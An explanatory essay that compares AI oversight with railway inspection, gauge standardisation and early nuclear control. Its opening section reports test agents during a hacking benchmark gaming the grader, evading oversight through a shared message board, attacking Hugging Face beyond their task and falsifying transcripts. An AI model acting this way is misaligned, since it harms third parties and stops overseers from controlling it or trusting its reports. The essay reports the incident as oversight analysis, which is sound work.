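In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The investigation that followed is the nearest thing in AI to a railway accident inquiry. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the research group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened.

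On 8 July OpenAI started experiments with ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, using tens of thousands of agents. Each agent receives software with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to break in and retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the test's developers had not realised that the weakness did not allow a break-in.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software from one shared store, and an agent with an impossible task started leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents found this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags and passed, but they wrongly expected an automated grader to read the records of their work and disqualify them, so hundreds of them started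 looking for ways to deceive it. On 11 July about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the grading worked. Some recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their task and did it anyway.

This investigation compares well with the railway reports as detective work. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and their reasoning at each step, whereas no inspector ever had such a record for a signalman. But the transcripts also had weaknesses that wreckage does not. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators checked, though only on a small scale. There was also so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

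The terms of the inquiry look worse than those of the railway inquiries. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Every railway inspector routinely said whether the proposed remedy would work, but these investigators could not, because the company's plans for preventing a repeat were also off limits.

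OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the gaps they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They published on 26 August, 44 days after the end of the period they studied, which is quick for something so complicated.

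METR took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. The main pressure was probably the risk that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. To their credit, the investigators say they knew of this risk and that it affected some of their wording, though they stand by their conclusions. An inspector after 1840, by contrast, could be as rude as Yolland without losing his right to enter the railway.

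The Decoder reports that METR wants independent inquiries to go further, tracing misbehaviour to its root causes, such as particular training runs that rewarded it, and judging whether the developer's remedies would address those causes. METR expects that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

Railway inspectors also examined lines before anything had gone wrong. The AI equivalent is outside review of a company's own account of its risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a 186-page account of this kind in August 2026. In it, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low".

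METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version and did no testing of their own. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

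This is a good argument for letting outsiders see the private version. Anyone who read only the public report would have judged the monitoring too favourably, with no way of knowing it. Anthropic had the right to block the review or cut any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions, but readers learned about the weakness only because the company allowed it.

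By then Anthropic had agreed to go further. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), which called for every frontier company to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

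On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR had begun work on this basis. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they received company computers, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. According to the article's headline, Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

The first results came out on 5 November, and they show both the value of this access and its limits. One question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because models that help to build better models could make progress faster than people can check it. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that development was twice as fast as in the previous year. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"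 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from this source had been low in July. But it did not merely repeat the company's view, since it also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

The public, however, cannot check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the cuts and describe roughly what kind of evidence was missing.

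Anthropic's reason for withholding details is respectable, and it has no close parallel in the railway reports. When Hutchinson explained why a brake had failed, every other railway company could benefit from reading his explanation. A detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research might help its competitors do the same, which would defeat the purpose. But Anthropic decides which details are too sensitive to publish, and it also has a commercial interest in secrecy. A government inspector with security clearance could read the full evidence and judge whether each cut was necessary, without publishing any of it.

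### A promise and a proposal

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it calls for:

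1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. This includes making sure that they don't break into computer systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

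The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

Railway companies also had internal controls, such as rule books, supervisors and boards of directors. The accord adds an outside auditor, but the auditor reports to a committee of the company being audited. The railway inspectors' influence came mostly from reporting to someone outside the company. The American government has also been secretive about its own reviews. It set up a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models under an executive order of 2 June, and on 9 September *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the president to publish the scheme's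 terms.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would have five elements: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and wider measures to slow the frontier. The government could block training that it judged too risky. Amodei opposes a general halt to AI development because he considers it neither feasible nor desirable.

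The power to block training resembles the 1842 power to postpone the opening of a railway, but it would be harder to use. The inspector in 1842 walked along a finished line, whereas an official would have no model to examine before a training run and would have to predict its abilities from the plans and from earlier models. Testing a finished model before its release would be easier and closer to what the railway inspectors did, but for AI that may be too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included an internal model that OpenAI was still testing, and the danger began when the company first let it run with access to other systems. If AI has an equivalent of a railway's opening day, it is probably that moment, and a useful power to delay would have to apply from then.

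The table compares the inspectors' position under the 1840 and 1871 Acts with that of METR, the most active outside evaluator.

| | Railways, 1840 | Railways, 1871 | METR and AI companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Legal right to enter and examine any railway | The same, plus power to summon staff and make them answer | By invitation; six days at OpenAI, near-employee access at Anthropic |
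| Independence | Army engineers on state pay; no recent railway directors or officers | Army engineers on state pay | Non-profit; took no fee from OpenAI, but relies on companies to let it in |
| Publication | At the government's discretion | The Board of Trade had to publish accident reports | The company can remove evidence; METR can disclose that it did |
| Power to stop | None; from 1842, the Board could delay a new line | The Board could delay a new line, but not order changes to an old one | None |

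METR sees more of a company's daily work than any railway inspector did, but in every other respect it is in a weaker position than the inspectors of 1871. It mainly lacks legal standing, which a legislature could grant without any advance in AI science.

### Whose rules would they be?

Many people distrust these proposals because of where they come from. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, because the law would make competitors adopt practices Anthropic already has.

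Karpf also expects embedded evaluators to lose their independence. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator doing similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before it collapsed. He argues that bank supervisors are different because the government places them in banks and can impose heavy fines. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

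Some evidence supports the suspicion about motives. A draft bill of Anthropic's that leaked in the autumn would have overridden a good deal of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), who follows AI policy closely and admires some of the company's work, judged the draft not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic had said in an earlier policy paper, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that federal law should displace state law only for the specific safety functions it covers.

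A rule can suit the company that proposes it and still protect the public. English railways that had already paid for automatic brakes lost nothing in 1889 when Parliament made their competitors buy them, and passengers were safer. It is more useful to ask whether each provision could hurt the company that wants it. A government power to block training could hurt Anthropic as much as any other company, but cancelling stricter state laws could only help it, so that provision deserves suspicion.

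Karpf is right about the danger with the evaluators, and his remedy is government enforcement. His objection applies much more to a voluntary arrangement, such as the White House accord, than to one required by law. Victorian inspectors could be tempted too. The 1840 Act barred recent railway officers from the job, but it did not stop inspectors from joining the industry later. Henry Tyler, who inspected railways for more than 20 years, later became president of Canada's Grand Trunk Railway. The system could tolerate this because it did not depend on one man's character. The state paid the inspectors and chose which of them to send, the companies had to let them in, and after 1871 the Board had to publish their accident reports, even if the company objected.

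## How did railways settle on a common track gauge?

While inspectors urged railway companies to buy better brakes and signals, the companies also had to settle a simpler question, the gauge, or distance between the two rails. A train built for one gauge can't run on another. A common gauge is a compatibility standard, a specification that lets separately built systems work together, whether or not it makes them safer. AI companies have recently agreed on several such standards within months, while European committees have spent more than three years on safety-related standards for AI and have published one. The history of gauge helps explain this difference in speed.

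### Two gauges meet at Gloucester

George Stephenson laid his rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, roughly the width of the colliery wagonways where he had learned his trade, and most British engineers copied him. Isambard Kingdom Brunel instead chose a broad gauge of 7 feet, later 7 feet and a quarter of an inch, for the Great Western Railway from London to Bristol. He wanted faster and more powerful engines, with larger wheels to reduce friction.

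Brunel admitted in 1838 that a difference of gauge was "undoubtedly an inconvenience" and that it practically ruled out a broad-gauge line running north from London, where other companies had already built. He thought it would do little harm in the west, where nobody had built yet. But the networks grew, and in 1844 a broad-gauge line met one of Stephenson's gauge, then called narrow, at Gloucester. Everything travelling between Birmingham and Bristol had to change trains there.

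In July 1845 the government appointed three commissioners to look into the gauge question: the astronomer George Airy, the mathematician Peter Barlow and Sir Frederic Smith, who had been the first head of the railway inspectors. The Spectator's *Uniformity of Gauge* reprints much of their report and the evidence they heard. The commissioners thought that express passengers, who carried little luggage, could put up with changing trains, but they called the change "an intolerable evil" for a full ordinary train at night.

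Changes of gauge disrupted goods traffic most. Packers put heavy items at the bottom of a wagon and light ones on top, then covered the load with a sheet. Carriers preferred to send wagons out half empty rather than uncover them on the way and risk theft. At Birmingham, five-sixths of the wagons went through without anyone rearranging the load, but at Gloucester, where the gauge changed, porters had to unpack every wagon. Coal broke when they shovelled it across, and cattle that had already made one railway journey refused to get into a second wagon. The army also worried about changes of gauge, because it planned to keep its troops inland and rush them to wherever an enemy landed.

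Inventors proposed ways around the problem. One was an axle on which the wheels could slide in or out. The commissioners rejected it because a train's safety would then depend on an attendant adjusting as many as a hundred wagons in a hurry, often in the dark. Another was to pack goods in loose boxes, much like modern shipping containers, that a crane could move from one truck to another. Railways had tried this with coal, and it had usually failed.

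### Why the slower gauge won

The commissioners recommended the narrow gauge even though the broad gauge won the speed trials. The Great Western's broad-gauge engine Ixion reached about 60 miles an hour with an 80-ton train. The best narrow-gauge engine reached a little over 50 with a lighter train, and another ran off the rails and fell over.

The usual explanation is that the narrow gauge was already too common to change. Britain had 1,901 miles of narrow-gauge railway, almost seven times the 274 miles of broad gauge. Narrowing a line was also easier than widening it, since a narrow-gauge train fits through a broad-gauge tunnel but not the other way round. The commission estimated that converting the whole broad-gauge network, including engines and carriages, would cost £1,080,000, or about £3,900 a mile.

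But The Spectator's *Railway Gauges*, which summarised the report in February 1846, noted that the commissioners would not have preferred the broad gauge even if they had ignored the money already spent on the narrow. An average Great Western passenger train weighed 67 tons and carried about 47 people in carriages that could hold 224. A narrow-gauge train carrying 85 people weighed about 42 tons. By the Great Western's own measurements, a narrow-gauge engine could pull 45 tons as fast as a broad-gauge engine pulled 67, so it could easily handle ordinary passenger trains. The commissioners doubted the wisdom of paying for extra power that was "so seldom called into action".

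This was a sensible judgement about ordinary traffic, though it didn't prove that 4 feet 8½ inches was the best width. Hansard records a complaint in the House of Lords that the commissioners had not properly considered a medium gauge. The government more or less agreed. Sir George Clerk, presenting its plan to the Commons in June 1846, said engineers starting afresh would probably choose a slightly wider gauge.

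Brunel objected to any uniform gauge. He told the commissioners that rivalry between the two systems had produced the express train, and that the public would lose if that rivalry ended. The Great Western's secretary added that putting every railway on the inferior gauge would be worse than having two gauges. According to Hansard, Henry Labouchere, an opposition politician who broadly supported the government's plan, was also reluctant to suppress one system while railways were so young and improving every year. The risk of suppressing a system that is still improving remains the best argument against settling a standard early.

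### A law full of exceptions

The commissioners wanted every new railway to use the narrow gauge, and hoped someone would find a fair way to convert the old broad-gauge lines. Parliament had approved the broad gauge, so ministers thought it unjust to make the companies pay for the conversion, but they would not make taxpayers pay either. In February, The Spectator had hoped Parliament would take up the idea of conversion, because it expected the savings from less damage to goods at the junctions to cover the cost within a few years.

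The Gauge Act became law on 18 August 1846 and set the gauge for new passenger railways at 4 feet 8½ inches in Great Britain and 5 feet 3 inches in Ireland. Existing broad-gauge railways and lines that Parliament had already authorised were exempt, and a new line could use another gauge if its own Act of Parliament specified one. Many of these exceptions made sense individually, because building a narrow-gauge extension to a broad-gauge line would have created another place where the gauge changed, as it did at Gloucester. Together, the exceptions let the broad-gauge network keep growing for about twenty years.

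The Great Western began converting its lines in the late 1860s. It finished over the weekend of 20 to 23 May 1892, when workers in the west of England converted the last 213 miles of track, a figure from Network Rail's *Why the end of the gauge war didn’t standardise Britain’s railway* (2021). The Act, by then almost 46 years old, had kept the broad gauge out of most of the country but left the company to decide when to give it up.

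### Thirteen thousand miles in two days

American railroads had an even greater mixture of gauges. Each company's chief engineer chose one, usually for a local line that nobody expected to join a national network. By the Civil War in the 1860s, the United States had nine regions, each with its own main gauge. In the 1850s a change of gauge could delay goods by a day.

Companies later learned to lift a carriage with a steam hoist and swap its wheels. This took only minutes for one carriage, but a long train might have to wait its turn, and the mismatched carriages damaged the track and could tip over on curves. By the early 1880s most of the country had moved to Stephenson's gauge, except in the South, where about 70 per cent of the track was 5 feet wide.

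*Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how the South's railroads changed their gauge. The main railroads and steamship lines there belonged to the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, a cartel they had formed in 1875 to stop price wars. It set freight rates and divided traffic among its members. At its convention in July 1885, the railroads agreed to change their gauge together, and in February 1886 they set the date.

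They chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, which was used by the Pennsylvania Railroad, an important connection. It was close enough to the standard gauge for trains to run on both. Workers prepared the track and adjusted some of the engines and carriages in advance. Traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May. Gangs then moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of line, finishing by midday on 1 June. The whole change cost at least $1.2 million.

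No law required any of this. The railroads needed to act together because one that converted alone might gain nothing. If a line on the northern edge of the South changed alone, the break in gauge would move from its northern end to its southern end. A railroad further inside the region would be worse off, since it would create a second break.

### Who gained?

Gross measured the effects using the cartel's own records, which cover shipments from four northern ports to thirteen southern cities between 1883 and 1890. On each of the 52 routes, customers could send goods all the way by rail or partly by steamship. Steamships avoided the break in gauge, so they served as a comparison for the railroads.

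A second comparison was between short routes and long ones. Changing gauge cost about the same on any journey, so it made up a larger share of the cost of a short one. If the conversion caused the railroads' gains, those gains should have been largest on the shorter routes, and they were. On the shortest quarter of routes, the railroads' average share of the traffic rose from 40 to 56 per cent. On the longest quarter, it went from 23 to 19 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

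But the total amount of freight grew no faster on short routes than on long ones. Prices hardly changed either. Gross found rate tables for 36 of the routes, with only a few small increases in the year after the conversion. The railroads saved money and took business from the steamships, and their customers got faster service at the old price. Investors seem to have expected this, since shares in southern railroads rose.

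The study covers only four years after the change, and its comparison of short routes with long ones would miss any increase in freight that the conversion caused equally on every route. Still, the prices are hard to explain without the cartel. Its members had to agree unanimously to change a rate or else take the matter to arbitrators, who often refused. Steamship companies had no reason to vote for lower rates when their own costs had not fallen.

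Gross also argues that the cartel helped bring about the conversion. It gave the companies a place to plan the change, and fixed prices let them keep the savings and recover the cost of converting. In his model, railroads in fierce competition would have had to pass all the savings on to customers, so none would have paid to convert. That conclusion seems too strong as history, because other American regions had already changed their gauges, and the Illinois Central, which did not belong to the cartel, converted its southern line alone in 1881. Gross accepts that the South might have converted without a cartel, though perhaps later and piece by piece.

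A government can also get competitors to act together without letting them fix prices, as Parliament did with train brakes in 1889.

### Why companies put off changing

Economists explain this history with three ideas. A network effect makes something more useful to each user as more people use it, as happens with a gauge when more lines share it. A switching cost is the expense of changing. Path dependence means that early choices, some of them accidental, shape later ones. In *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, Puffert (2001) argues that chance events determined which gauge each region adopted and how far that gauge spread, because every new line had a reason to match its neighbours.

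An example shows how the calculation changes over time. Suppose converting a mile of odd-gauge line costs £4,000, close to the commission's estimate. Suppose also that each odd-gauge mile causes £1 a year in transfer costs for every ten miles of railway on the main gauge, because a bigger network exchanges more traffic with the odd-gauge line. The £1 figure is invented.

| | At first | After both networks grow fourfold |
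|---|---|---|
| Odd-gauge line | 300 miles | 1,200 miles |
| Main-gauge line | 2,000 miles | 8,000 miles |
| Cost of converting | £1.2 million | £4.8 million |
| Transfer costs per year | £60,000 | £960,000 |
| Years to recover the cost | 20 | 5 |

Converting now costs four times as much, but transfers cost sixteen times as much per year. The companies therefore have a much stronger reason to convert than they did earlier, even though converting costs more and they have already paid for years of transfers. Real traffic grows less regularly than this, and a better steam hoist would delay conversion further by making transfers cheaper.

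Railways may also delay changing gauge even when the cost is small. The Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific, a southern railroad, spent about 1.6 times as much on the change as the break in gauge directly cost it each year. It could expect to recover the money in less than two years, but it waited for the other railroads, presumably because it needed its neighbours to change too.

Australia had no cartel covering the whole country and, before 1901, no national government. In the 1850s New South Wales and Victoria both planned to use the Irish gauge of 5 feet 3 inches. New South Wales then changed engineers and went back to Stephenson's gauge, but Victoria had already ordered its trains. Queensland chose 3 feet 6 inches to save money. Passengers between Sydney and Melbourne had to change trains at the border until 1962. In *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History*, Puffert still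 counts Australia's changes of gauge as an expensive burden on trade.

### A common gauge did not prevent collisions

The gauge commissioners also studied the causes of accidents, including collisions, wrongly set points, broken wheels and collapsing embankments, and concluded that nearly all of them had nothing to do with gauge. Two trains on the same track could collide just as easily at 4 feet 8½ inches as at 7 feet. Preventing such collisions required the block system, which most companies were much slower to adopt than a common gauge.

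The exception was trains that left the rails with no other obvious cause. The commissioners found 13 cases, 10 on the narrow gauge and 3 on the broad. The broad gauge had about twice as many per mile, but its trains ran faster and the narrow-gauge accidents were more deadly. Seven of the 13 had happened in the last seven months, and the commissioners blamed excessive speed for all seven. When they asked Brunel whether rivalry between companies might lead to dangerous speeds, he replied that the companies' own interests were a stronger check than anything anyone could invent, but the recent accidents suggest he was wrong.

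A company usually gains by adopting a compatibility standard, because it can then exchange traffic with everyone else who uses it. Nobody needs to inspect the company's gauge, since a train built for the wrong gauge won't run on the track. A safety standard usually costs the company money, while much of the benefit goes to passengers or the public. A company that ignores it may also run for years without an accident.

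Some standards serve both safety and compatibility. In 1893 the US Congress required railroads to fit couplers that joined automatically when two cars met, so that workers no longer had to stand between them. Companies that shared cars also had a business reason to agree on a design, because the couplers had to fit one another when cars moved from one company's trains to another's.

### Shared protocols for AI agents

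AI now has compatibility standards that spread much as a common gauge does. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems such as calendars and databases. Without a shared protocol, developers have to write a separate connection for each pair of application and tool. Ten applications and a hundred tools would need a thousand connections, but only 110 implementations if they all support the same protocol.

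In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects, and 49 organisations were founding members (Agentic AI Foundation, *AAIF turns one*). By 22 October 2026 the foundation had 305 members, including the US government's standards institute, NIST (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different makers communicate, joined in August (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). Membership doesn't prove that a company uses the protocols, but rivals don't usually gather around shared specifications this quickly.

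MCP has already gone through something like a change of gauge. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that the protocol's designers had in mind one application connected to a program on the same computer, with the connection staying open. This suited a single user better than large companies, which spread requests over many servers, because each server would need to know what had happened earlier in the conversation. The July 2026 version drops these lasting sessions. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls it a break with the earlier standard, and developers have to change their software to use it.

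The first design was partly wrong, and its maintainers replaced it in under two years, while the Great Western Railway took more than fifty to give up the broad gauge. Software is easier to convert because nobody has to stop trains and move rails, though each new program that depends on a protocol makes that protocol harder to change.

Like the southern cartel, the foundation gives competitors a way to agree on technology. But it publishes specifications that outsiders can use too, and it does not set its members' prices. If AI companies keep competing, their customers should get more of the benefit than southern shippers did.

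Like a common gauge, these protocols mostly make business easier. They don't establish that an agent will behave well, and they may increase the damage it can do, because they connect it to more systems.

### Europe's late standards

The European Union wants technical standards to help make AI safe. Its AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems in general terms, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn these into detailed specifications, called harmonised standards. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but those that do get a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume they meet the corresponding legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise.

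The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes progress so far. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the specifications in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on how AI providers should manage quality, came out in October 2026, more than three years after the request. The others are still in development. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

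By October, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, which include frontier AI. It refers companies to a code of practice instead, but companies that follow it get no presumption of conformity.

The delay looks less surprising given how long European standards usually take. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports an average of six years, which the Commission wants to cut to four. The committees working on AI had less than two. Their job was also harder than writing protocols. A developer can tell at once whether two programs connect, but experts still disagree about how to show that an AI system is safe enough, and a company that already sells one has little to gain from a strict test.

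Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the postponement only gave Brussels more time. There are also complaints about how the standards committees work. In late November the EU's ombudswoman, who investigates poor administration, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so it matters who sits on these committees and what they argue for.

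### Too early or too late?

Settling early on a slightly poor gauge did Britain little harm. Clerk may have been right that a wider one would have been better, but high-speed trains now run at about 200 miles an hour on Stephenson's gauge. Having two gauges did much more harm. For compatibility standards, agreeing on one adequate design usually matters more than finding the best one, especially when the design is easy to revise, as AI protocols are.

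Labouchere's case for keeping rival systems while a technology is young is stronger for AI safety tests than it was for track gauge. If every AI company uses the same weak test, they may all miss the same danger, whereas using several tests makes it more likely that one will find it. A weak harmonised standard would be worse still, because a company that followed it would also be presumed to have obeyed the law.

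This is a reason not to fix one test for many years, but it doesn't justify delaying all testing requirements. The EU made its rules for high-risk systems depend heavily on the standards, so when the standards were late, the rules were late too. Lawmakers could instead require companies now to test for particular dangers and show the results to outsiders, and let a standards body revise the methods every year. The Commission's October proposal would also clarify the use of common specifications, which can substitute for full standards that aren't ready.

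Agent protocols might also carry some safety rules, as the American couplers did. The latest version of MCP tightens the rules on authorisation, which govern what an agent may use. A protocol could also require agents to identify themselves and keep a record of what they do. If these features were part of the compulsory core, a company that left them out could not connect to everyone else, so it would have a business reason to include them. They would be easiest to add now, before much more software depends on the current design. But the members decide what is compulsory, and they probably won't require a feature that is expensive or slows their agents down unless a law requires it.

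## Why did the first plan for nuclear control fail and later treaties succeed?

Parliament could order British railway companies to fit better brakes, but nobody could give orders to the governments that built nuclear weapons, so any rule for them had to be one that rivals would accept. In 1946 the United States, the only country with the bomb, offered to give it up under a plan for international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Yet in 1963 the same two governments agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, and in 1970 a treaty against the spread of the bomb came into force. By then the balance of power had changed, and the later treaties demanded much less than the 1946 plan.

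### An international owner for uranium

The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and the American government needed a proposal to take to it. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, asked a group of experts to write one. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the group, which finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) follows the plan from its origins to its defeat.

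The experts did not think inspections alone would work. The same mines, refineries and reactors can supply a power station or a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. They proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own and run the world's uranium mines and every plant that produced material for bombs. Countries could still do research and run power stations on fuel from the authority. If a country then opened its own uranium mine, it would clearly be breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave.

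The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none could seize them all if the system broke down. The United States would hand over its plants, material and bombs in stages, with the bombs last. The report gave no date for the United States to stop making more bombs.

Part of the plan relied on the experts' belief that the authority could "denature" fuel, treating it so that nobody could use it in a bomb. This is impossible, so the fuel in national power stations would have been more dangerous than they thought.

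### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan, and gave him the power to change it. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report. On 14 June he told the commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

Baruch made three important changes. He left mining and refining to private companies, which the authority would only license and inspect. He wanted an early survey of Soviet uranium, at a stage when the United States would reveal nothing comparable. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. The original report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Each of the five permanent members of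 the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, but under Baruch's plan no country could use its veto to protect itself from punishment.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy all they had within three months after it took effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building some.

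When the commission voted at the end of December, ten members supported Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement, so the Soviet abstention was in effect a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

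### Five explanations for the failure

Historians and AI researchers have blamed the first plan's failure on the order of its steps, secrecy, national sovereignty, mistrust, and terms that would have preserved the American lead. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were so many obstacles that removing any one would probably not have saved the plan. Their evidence still helps show which obstacles mattered most.

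Baruch turned the dispute over sovereignty into a public quarrel about the veto, which was probably the least important issue. Acheson and others pointed out at the time that if a great power broke the agreement, the rest would have to decide whether to go to war with it, however the Security Council voted. But Baruch had told Americans so often that removing the veto was essential that he could hardly compromise on it.

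The order of the steps in the Baruch Plan was a problem. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The plan required it to disclose information about both before the United States decided whether to continue. An earlier American plan, from December 1945, had allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete, so some flexibility was possible.

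Inspections posed a deeper problem that a better sequence would not have solved. To reassure the Americans, inspectors would have needed to see every important Soviet atomic plant, which would have given American bombers a list of targets. Stalin opposed any foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union, so sovereignty mattered much more here than in the argument over the veto.

Secrecy was harmful mostly because it made Americans overconfident. In September 1944 two of the government's leading science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb programme, thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the industry, and compared it to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. One American war plan assumed that the American nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956. People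 who expected to stay ahead for a decade saw little reason to negotiate away their lead. Secrecy did less to keep the Soviets ignorant, since they had spies in the American programme. They also printed 30,000 Russian copies of a technical history that the American government had published.

Mistrust was also growing quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and in early 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of the year the American government had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Soviet diplomats were doing much the same, while trying to learn about the American programme.

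The complaint that the plan would preserve American dominance was largely fair. The newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could keep making bombs for most of the process. A Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation expected the United States to control any international authority in practice, since its allies dominated the United Nations. The United States would also still have known how to build bombs after surrendering the ones it had.

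But a fairer plan would probably have failed too. Stalin fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945, and 40 years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that they know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so this is uncertain. They think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength between the two countries.

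### The test ban of 1963

By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs and missiles. The United States had about 28,000 warheads to the Soviet Union's 4,000, but each country could kill millions of people in the other. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments.

People also had a more immediate reason to object to nuclear tests, which were causing harm in peacetime, including in countries that had no bombs. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust, and one of the crew died. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and children's teeth.

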